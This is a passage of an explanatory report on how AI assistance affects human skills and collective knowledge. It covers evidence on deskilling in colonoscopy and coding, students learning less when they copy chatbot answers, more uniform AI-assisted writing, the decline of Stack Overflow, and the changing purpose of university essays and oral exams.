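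To distinguish a habit from a lost skill, the researchers would then remove the program and record detection each week. A quick recovery would suggest habit. They would also need to know how long doctors took to withdraw the scope, to see whether they were hurrying, and laboratory results for growths of every size, to see which ones doctors had begun to miss.

Such a trial would have to be large. By the standard formula, it would need about 1,250 colonoscopies in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25%, and about 7,700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 26%. The real numbers would be higher, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar and the trial would compare changes instead of single rates. The experienced doctors in Norway did just over 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase.

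The ACCEPT trial, which supplied the Polish data, was still running in early 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*. It may show whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer. But the trial cannot by itself settle whether doctors lose skill after using AI, because randomly choosing which days have AI does not create a group of doctors who have never used it.

Recruiting that group is getting harder. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (American Gastroenterological Association, 2026) describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system. About three-quarters said they used the AI program in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Researchers can still compare these doctors with their own records from before the program arrived,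 but doctors who train with it from the start will have none.

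## Programmers and students: good results without learning

Like doctors who train with a detection program, people who learn a job or a school subject while AI does part of the work have no earlier record of working alone. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes what Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told the New York Times about medical students: "We're increasingly calling it never-skilling."

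Never-skilling is harder to see than deskilling. The Polish clinics could look up what their endoscopists had found the autumn before. But suppose an AI assistant has written most of a programmer's code since her first week at work. Her programs run, her manager is satisfied, and she doesn't notice that she lacks a skill she never had. Even if her manager tested her without the assistant, a poor result would prove little, because most beginners do badly. To find out how much the assistant kept her from learning, someone would have to compare her with a similar person who learned the same work without it.

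Such comparisons involve three measures. Assisted performance is how well people do a task with the tool. Unassisted performance is how well they do it after the tool is gone, preferably after a delay and on new problems. The third is what they can later do with what they learned, such as picking up the next topic or judging whether an AI system's work is sound.

The first two can move in opposite directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites a long-standing finding in the psychology of learning that people often learn more durably when practice feels hard than when it goes smoothly. If the struggle is part of how people learn, a tool that removes it can improve their current work but reduce what they know later.

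### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the engineers as mostly junior, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

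Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible and told them a quiz would follow. Everyone took the quiz without AI.

The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, where people had to find why code failed. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI completed it. An employer who saw only the finished programs would have preferred the AI group.

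Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them to debug. Those with AI used it in six ways.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
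| Relied on it repeatedly to find errors or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it. But people chose their own way of working, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the best score in the table comes from a group of two people.

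The quiz came minutes after the task, so it does not show whether the gap would last. The engineers did have some sense of the difference, since those with AI rated their learning lower.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping a comparison group. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. They had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could record people's screens.

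### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

The engineers were adults learning one new tool, whereas Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. Their experiment ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum.

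In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on a set of problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor based on the same model, but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given this tutor the correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

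The table shows average scores out of 100, after Bastani and colleagues adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| Practice period | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65 | 32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. (Anthropic also reports a gap of "17%" among the engineers, but that means 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The students' gap was about five points.)

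Students did not notice the harm. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had done worse on the exam or learned less. Those who used the hint-giving tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but their exam scores were no higher. A teacher judging by practice scores would have concluded that the tutor had more than doubled what students could do.

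The chatbot could have harmed students by teaching them mistakes, since it answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly. If so, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that resembled the ones it tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that its reasoning errors had this effect. They also found that its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students could have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Most students with this chatbot simply asked for the answer, and they seem to have copied it without reading it closely.

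If copying caused the harm, making chatbots more accurate won't remove it, and students may copy more. The tutor prevented most of the loss, probably because it withheld answers. But it also had the correct solutions, and the experiment did not test the two features separately.

### Brain recordings and memory

In a better-known 2025 study, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

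*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in the last session, which tested whether the effect lingered when ChatGPT users wrote without it. In a comment on the ChatGPT study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticised its small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings, and inconsistencies in how it reported the results. They also doubted that others could reproduce the analysis. Lower brain activity is unsurprising when a tool does some of the work, and does not by itself mean that anyone learned less.

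*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also supports the finding about recall. In that study, 55 students wrote code with or without AI and then tried to recall a line of it. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those with it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But on one task the students without AI had worked nearly twice as long, which may be the only reason they remembered more.

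### When students learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI tool. These students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders gave slightly higher ratings to new essays they wrote without AI.

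These gains are somewhat uncertain. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it roughly halves the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second week, but by then the gain was just short of statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of a class to just above the 57th percentile. Many studies in this field test specially designed tutors, so that average may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

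A good AI tutor may be about as useful as a human one. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, made equivalent gains with either. Some claims of larger benefits have not held up. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) describes a retracted analysis that reported a gain of 0.867 standard deviations. Critics pointed out that the analysis's chart implied a figure nearer 0.5, and that one of the studies it included had also been retracted.

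In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with and without AI spent almost the same time on the task, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Most of them asked the chatbot to explain things. A few had it do the work, and their first essays got much higher grades than those of students without AI. A week later, when they wrote alone, they had lost that advantage. This group probably had fewer than ten students, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

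Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly chose some learners and steered them away from copying, for example by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the one in Turkey, and in four of them the steered learners did better on later tests. But even these experiments controlled only which tool or instructions learners received, and as Fan points out, nobody has been able to control how much of the thinking people actually do.

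### Thirty months of homework

Most of these studies lasted an hour or a few weeks. Fan describes a longer one, in which people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, covered a much longer period. They obtained up to 30 months of homework and exam results for 26,811 secondary students in a county in central China. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, if ever. The researchers grouped students by the month they started and compared each group's change in scores since the month before they started with the change among students who never did.

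Before the users started using AI, the two groups had almost identical scores. Within about six months of starting, users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Results on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly, because those exams cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, results were 24% lower on the high school exam and 18% lower on the college exam.

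About four-fifths of the users did their homework faster than the fastest students without AI and still got high marks, which suggests that they were copying. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

The students decided when to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of the country. Their child might then turn to AI for help and also do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students without AI had their scores fall that much within six months, so such shocks could explain only a small part of the result.

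The size of the effect is still a reason for caution. It equals 1.4 standard deviations of students' monthly averages, or about 0.7 on the scale most education studies use. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials in education. The loss after five months of use also seems to have shrunk, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by mid-2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

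Records from an American maths platform suggest a similar change in how students study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that use interactive graphs. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, but did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. Fan reports that scores on supervised retention tests fell over the same period, while unsupervised scores rose.

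### What schools and employers record

Many schools could easily calculate that contrast between supervised and unsupervised scores and use it as an indicator, provided they give both kinds of test. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* notes that students do many course assignments at home without supervision, and that most online courses have no supervised assessment at all. Marks for unsupervised work used to be a reasonable proxy for what a student could do alone, but now that AI is available, they measure assisted performance.

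The Chinese schools had records of both homework and exam marks. In the months after students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their exam marks fell. But the schools had no record of who was using AI until the 2025 survey, so a teacher could have seen a class getting worse at exams without knowing why.

Employers mostly see assisted work, which is a poor guide to what a programmer could do alone. Shen and Tamkin cite research that measured programmers' productivity by the number of code changes and software builds they completed, but such counts do not measure unassisted ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people consistently scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterwards without it.

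The AI companies have the largest records. Fan describes an index Anthropic built from more than four million conversations. It shows which tasks people brought to the assistant and what they got back, but not whether they could do more by themselves afterwards. Fan found no large-scale study that linked people's use of general-purpose assistants to their later ability to work without them.

Some organisations already test unassisted ability for their own reasons. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a programming site that enforces no restriction on AI. The two leading international contests ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao's results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to supplement practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. Both groups can produce the same work on Codeforces.

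Hardly anyone measures how well people can later learn or judge. In China, exam losses grew for six months before levelling off. Strömberg and colleagues think students who missed earlier material may also have absorbed less of what came next, though students were also getting better at handing over their homework to AI. A more direct test would measure how quickly both groups learn something new without AI, or how many deliberate mistakes they find in AI-written work.

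### Whether skill with AI replaces the older skill

Some people would object that if programmers will always have an AI assistant, tests should measure how well they work with it, and that testing them without one is like testing an accountant without a calculator. This objection is convincing for some skills. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because people can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search.

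The reply is less convincing if working well with AI depends on the older skill. *How AI Is Changing What It Means to Learn*, an essay from the CUNY Graduate Center, describes lower-skilled workers who used the same AI tools as higher-skilled ones but won fewer contracts and got lower ratings. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The Turkish students still copied a chatbot's arithmetic errors after plenty of practice with it.

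Anthropic reports that Claude lets its staff work in areas of software engineering they would once have avoided, but some worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. One said that when output is so quick to produce, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something."

None of this proves that the older skill will stay necessary. The lower-skilled workers may have differed from the others in many ways, and AI systems may become better than people at checking code. People would then need less skill at debugging, but they would still need to know enough to ask for the right program and tell whether they had got it. No one knows how much knowledge that takes, or whether people can learn it without first writing programs themselves.

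The reply is weaker in schools, because nobody needs a student's solution to an equation. The student solves it to learn algebra, and may need algebra to understand next year's physics. Essays can have other purposes, but the finished essay is often worth less than what the student learned by writing it.

An employer could test the reply directly by comparing two groups of programmers, one that learned the work before using AI and one that had AI from the start. Both groups would use AI assistants on difficult problems, including some that the assistant gets wrong. If the second group did as well as the first, the employer would have good reason to stop worrying about the older skill, at least for that kind of work. If it did worse, never-skilling would have lowered performance even with AI's help, and the employer's usual records might have missed the loss because most tasks are easier than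 these problems.

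## Variety in writing and public answers: losses visible only in the aggregate

Testing programmers or students one at a time reveals a loss only if someone has become worse at something. But a group can lose variety even when each member's work improves. If a hundred people each write a better story with help from the same chatbot, the stories may be more alike than they would have been without it, and nobody could tell by reading just one.

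### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this on 293 people in Britain. Each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third, chosen at random, wrote alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had help.

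Writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those who wrote alone. Usefulness here meant how publishable a story was and how well it suited its readers. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative ones did about equally well with or without AI.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group was 0.87 points higher among writers offered one AI idea than among those who wrote alone, and 0.72 points higher among those offered five. The scores of all the stories by people writing alone fell within 8.1 points of one another, so the increases equal about a tenth of that range. The stories probably became more alike because writers stayed close to the AI's suggestions. Their stories were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than the stories of people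 who had never seen any.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer who wants good ratings has a reason to use the AI but might still wish that fewer others did, because readers get a narrower range of stories if most writers use it.

### How to measure similarity

Researchers compare stories using an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow, and the cosine similarity of two texts measures how closely their arrows point in the same direction. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the others in its group and multiplied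 the score by 100.

An invented example gives each story two numbers, the first for how much it is about danger and the second for how much it is about friendship. All the arrows have length 1, so there is no need to divide by their lengths.

| Writer | Story written alone | Rating | Story written with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 5 | (0.96, 0.28) | 6 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 7 |
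| Chloe | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 |

When Ana and Ben write alone, their stories have a similarity of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. When they write with AI, it is 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.8. Across all three pairs of writers, average similarity rises from 0.47 to 0.90. Every rating goes up by a point, but a reader who wants a story purely about friendship can no longer find one.

A single score does not show in what way texts have become alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that essays can converge in their claims, themes, examples, narrative elements or phrasing. Two essays in the same style may still reach opposite conclusions, and most people would probably mind convergence in style less than convergence in conclusions.

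### Evidence from essays and research

Several other experiments have found that people's work becomes more alike when they use language models. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites two. In one, people who wrote argumentative essays with a language model produced a less diverse set of essays. In the other, people's ideas became more alike even though each person felt more productive. The paper describes the support from controlled studies as partial. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the texts more uniform and less complex but left their core content the same.

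*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. The studies compared people with a model working alone, so the difference is probably smaller when people use AI for only part of an essay.

Competition between AI companies may not do much to preserve variety in writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that people's writing converges even when they use models from different companies.

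In science, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million research papers from 1980 to 2024 as another case in which individuals gain while the range of their collective work narrows. Most of that period came before chatbots, and the analysis counted older kinds of machine learning as AI. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been working on a narrower range of topics.

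Convergence is not inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the story experiment with 300 plots that a model had written in the roles of ten personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone, and there was some evidence of greater variety among writers who saw only one plot. In the original experiment, GPT-4 received the same one-line prompt every time a writer requested an idea about the sea, so some of the convergence may have come from reusing the same prompt.

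Outside an experiment, a writer gains little by making her story less like strangers' stories, so the company that runs the chatbot would probably have to vary its suggestions itself.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that studies have covered only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, and have mainly shown that AI can reduce variety. These studies do not establish how much variety everyday writing has lost. Everyday speech is even harder to study, because few people keep recordings of ordinary conversations from before they used chatbots.

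### The decline of Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, a public website, programmers post questions, other programmers answer them for free, and readers vote on both. The site publishes its records, so people could notice its decline without running an experiment. It is harder to find out how much of the decline AI caused and whether the decline matters.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow in the first six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The number of questions and answers posted each week fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. But weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so the researchers needed to compare Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect.

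The study compared Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The others were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. After six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The average fall over the six months was 15% for all posts and 10% for questions alone, though chance is a more plausible explanation for the 10% figure than for the 15% figure.

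Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. They also explain that nobody can repeat the calculation for later years, because the four sites stopped being a valid comparison group once good models became available in Russia and China and models became much better at mathematics. The estimate exists because researchers collected the data while some programmers still had little access to the tool.

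The decline since then has been much larger. The German trade site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly counts.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts omit deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper. As KIberblick points out, the monthly number had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many programmers blame that earlier fall on the site's culture, because moderators closed questions quickly and beginners often got a harsh reception.

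Stack Overflow's owners say the site is not dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes an October 2026 reply in which the site's head of community acknowledged that 64% of the people in its latest survey visited less often for simple questions. The head of community added that developers also report asking harder questions and using the site to verify AI answers, and that AI systems still draw on what people wrote there.

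### Answers, records and newcomers

Visitors to Stack Overflow mainly wanted answers, and chatbots have replaced the site well for that purpose. They respond in seconds and never close a question as a duplicate. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) cites studies in which even early models matched or beat the site's answers on some tasks, such as fixing compiler errors.

The exchange also left a public record. Someone with the same problem two years later could find the answer, its date, and perhaps a comment warning that it no longer worked in the latest version. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out that when people ask an AI privately, no community checks the answer and no searchable archive keeps it. The AI company may keep the conversation, but other programmers can't read or correct it.

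How much of the record is missing depends on which questions people stopped asking. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade a sample of questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in topics the site already covered well, where one more answer would have added the least.

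The public record of hard problems, like that of easy ones, is probably growing much more slowly than before, even though hard problems now dominate the questions still being asked. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the same shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from roughly 16,000 in November 2022 to a little over 2,000 in December 2025.

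Finally, newcomers to the site could become experts. Someone would ask a basic question, return with a harder one, and eventually answer other people's. *Help Converts Newcomers, Not Veterans* (Strahringer, Prüß and Riemer, 2026) links receiving help on Stack Overflow to newcomers becoming contributors. A beginner who asks a chatbot gets the answer but never meets the people who might have drawn her in. Apart from any loss to her own learning, the community loses someone who might later have helped others.

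SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Junlei Du and colleagues of seven sister sites of Stack Overflow between 2016 and 2025. On the AI and data science sites, the share of newcomers still active a year later fell from 11.5% before ChatGPT to 6.0% afterwards. It fell from 12.7% to 9.7% on the statistics, physics and chemistry sites, and from 6.9% to 5.1% on the cooking and travel sites. Among frequent users of the AI and data science sites, the share fell only from 57.7% to 54.1%, which could be due to chance.

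The largest fall occurred where chatbots give the most useful answers, which suggests that AI was part of the cause. But ChatGPT may also have changed who arrives. If people now post only when a chatbot hasn't solved their problem, more newcomers may have a single difficult question and no wish to stay. Activity on the AI and data science sites also peaked in 2020, well before ChatGPT's release.

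Evidence about newcomers on Stack Overflow is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell only slightly in the first six months, while posts by more experienced users fell more. They cite a study by Burtch and colleagues that used a different method and found a sharp fall among new users. Experts may be leaving as well. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

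AI also helps some people take part. Kim and colleagues found that users who had mostly asked questions began posting more answers after ChatGPT arrived. But their answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) suggests that newcomers to Wikipedia may similarly use AI to skip the small tasks through which editors used to learn and go straight to creating articles.

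### Why ratings miss these losses

Suppose a thousand programmers hit the same error in new software and each asks a chatbot. All of them get a correct answer and give it five stars. Before chatbots, one of them might have asked in public, a stranger might have answered, and the other 999 could have found the page. The programmers are at least as satisfied as they would have been then, because they waited less. But their ratings don't measure the loss of the public page, or what it was like for the stranger not to be needed.

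Ratings of individual posts fail to show the loss for a similar reason. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in how readers voted on posts while the number of posts was falling. Kim and colleagues even found that askers accepted a larger share of the answers from established experts. If the weakest posts disappear first, average quality can keep rising until almost no posts are left.

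A loss of variety in stories likewise can't be seen in any single story. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment rated their own stories about the same with or without AI, so they noticed neither the improvement that readers saw nor the growing similarity between stories.

Users may not miss the public record even after it has stopped growing. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* describes developers who now see Stack Overflow as more of an archive. They may not need it themselves, but they learned to program while it was busy, and someone starting now may have different needs.

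### When less variety or traffic is harmless

A fall in variety or traffic may harm no one. When a hundred students all solve an equation correctly, their solutions become more alike, and safety instructions should be alike. Even in fiction, some of the lost variety may have come from stories that hardly anyone enjoyed.

Similarly, a site may receive fewer questions because it has already answered most of them. The old answers remain available, and many of the questions no longer asked concerned well-covered topics. But duplicates can explain only a little of the early decline, because they make up about 3% of posts, according to an estimate cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

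The same researchers worried in 2024 that fewer public answers would leave future AI models short of training data. Since then, models have become far better at programming even though people now post almost no new questions, so the models evidently did not need a steady supply of them. KIberblick considers it an open question whether models can learn new software from documentation and code alone.

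People may also have moved elsewhere. Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for company. If beginners meet experienced programmers there, the community may have lost a website but kept what was valuable about it.

### Indicators for a whole group

Detecting these losses requires measuring the group directly. For variety, a statistics office could give a new random sample of people the same writing task every year, let them use whatever tools they normally use, and use an embedding model to calculate how similar their texts are. Archives of older writing could extend the series back to before 2022. If the office later adopted a better model, it would have to score all the old texts again to keep the results comparable across years.

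The office could test whether lower variety hurts readers by showing each reader twenty stories from an earlier year and twenty from a later one, then asking for a favourite from each set. In the example above, the reader who wants a story purely about friendship might prefer Ben's old story, rated 6, to any of the new ones. If most readers liked their favourite from the later set better, the convergence would not yet have hurt them, though it might still leave later writers with fewer ideas to build on.

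*Coding Alone?* suggests a possible indicator for public knowledge. It compares how much people produce on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with how much they take part in its public discussions and reviews. The link between the two has weakened within the same person's record. Contacts with new people and across projects declined more moderately, and the study leaves open whether people now exchange the same knowledge through other channels.

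Two further checks would more directly measure what people valued about Stack Overflow. Each year, testers could sample newly reported software problems and see how many a person without an AI subscription could solve from public pages. Researchers could also follow each year's beginners, wherever they go for help, and count how many are answering other people's questions five years later.

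## Essays, apologies and written reasons: practices whose purpose is disputed

People who disagree about whether the decline of Stack Overflow matters can still agree on how many questions programmers post there. With a university essay, it is hard to agree even on what to count. Suppose three history lecturers set the same essay. Anna wants to find out what her students know. Boris thinks building an argument teaches them to think. Carla believes anyone with a history degree should have written some history. While students wrote their own essays, the assignment suited all three lecturers, so they had no reason to argue. If the department now replaces the essay with an oral exam, Anna will be satisfied. Boris and Carla will object for different reasons, and neither can point to an agreed purpose that the department has abandoned.

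The essay is a contested practice, meaning that the people who take part in it or rely on it disagree about whether or why it is valuable. Such a practice can disappear without people agreeing that something was lost, because they would first have to agree on what it was for.

### Three functions of writing

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, distinguish three reasons to care how a text came about. The text may be evidence of something about the writer that is otherwise hard to observe (the evidentiary function). The work of writing may form the writer's knowledge, skill or judgement (the formative function). Or the way the text came about may be part of what gives it its standing (the constitutive function), as when a will is valid only if it was signed according to the proper procedure. Someone who cares only about the quality of the finished text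 will see no loss if AI produces one just as good.

The essay can have all three functions. Suppose a student, Leila, spends two weeks on an essay about why the French Revolution turned violent. Her teacher, Anna, could once infer from a good essay that Leila had read the sources and could weigh them against one another, because students who had not done the reading found it much harder to write one. AI removes most of that difference, so Anna can no longer draw this inference, even about students who never use AI. She notices as soon as she starts marking, because she still has to give everyone a grade. Leila also loses, because her honest work no longer earns her much credit.

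In the second week, Leila finds that her best paragraph does not support her conclusion, so she changes the conclusion. Boris sets essays to prompt this kind of discovery. He thinks composing and revising sentences is part of thinking, not just a way to record finished thoughts. If AI writes the essay, Leila misses that work. Experiments on learning can detect some of the effect within weeks, but much of it may appear only years later, when colleagues rely on her judgement. By then, nobody is likely to connect her mistakes with an essay she did not write.

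The constitutive function is harder to see. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour illustrate it with a book by Bob Dylan. In 2022, fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies compared photographs and found that the signatures were identical, because a machine had made them. The signatures looked right, but the fans had wanted books that Dylan had signed. Similarly, Carla thinks an essay is an achievement only if the student did the work. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, whom Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour cite, argues that an achievement includes a difficult process and its product, so two equally good books can be unequal achievements. Whether the work is an achievement probably matters little for a weekly essay that Leila will throw away, and much more for a dissertation.

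### An oral exam as the replacement

The table shows what happens to each function if AI writes the essay and the department adds an oral exam.

| Function of the essay | Who loses it | When the loss appears | What an oral exam restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what a student can do | Markers, employers and honest students | Almost at once | Much of the evidence of understanding, but little about building a long argument |
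| Forming the student's abilities | The student, and later anyone who relies on her judgement | Over years, if anyone notices | Practice in explaining, but not in composing and revising |
| Being the student's own achievement | The student, and readers who care who wrote it | When someone learns how the text came about | Nothing for the essay, though a good defence is an achievement too |

*You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) describes a biomedical engineering class at Cornell University in which students hand in written problem sets and then answer questions about them for 20 minutes. The professor, Chris Schaffer, and his assistants grade only the oral defence. Schaffer hopes this will lead students to do the problems themselves, or at least understand them well enough to explain them. But a student could have AI solve the problems and then study the solutions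 until she could defend them. She might learn a lot that way without learning how to find a solution herself.

Schaffer's exams also take time, more than 23 hours per round for 70 students. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) attributes the earlier decline of oral exams to their cost, not to any failure as a test. It describes one course that used an AI examiner with two successive classes, of 36 and 37 students. Barba and Stegner instead examined 58 students at George Washington University in small groups over two days, asking them to write code while explaining their reasoning (*The Conversational Exam*, 2026). They let students use AI under supervision, so the exam tested something closer to how programmers now work.

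Oral exams can also distort the evidence. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, point out that two equally capable students may have had very different amounts of practice at academic discussion. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey told them about departments that had introduced oral exams: "They're assessing it, but they're not teaching it." Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that examiners who mark fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. An oral exam is therefore a new proxy with its own errors, and comparing this year's oral marks with old essay marks will not show a department whether its students have become better or worse.

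### Condolences, apologies and public comments

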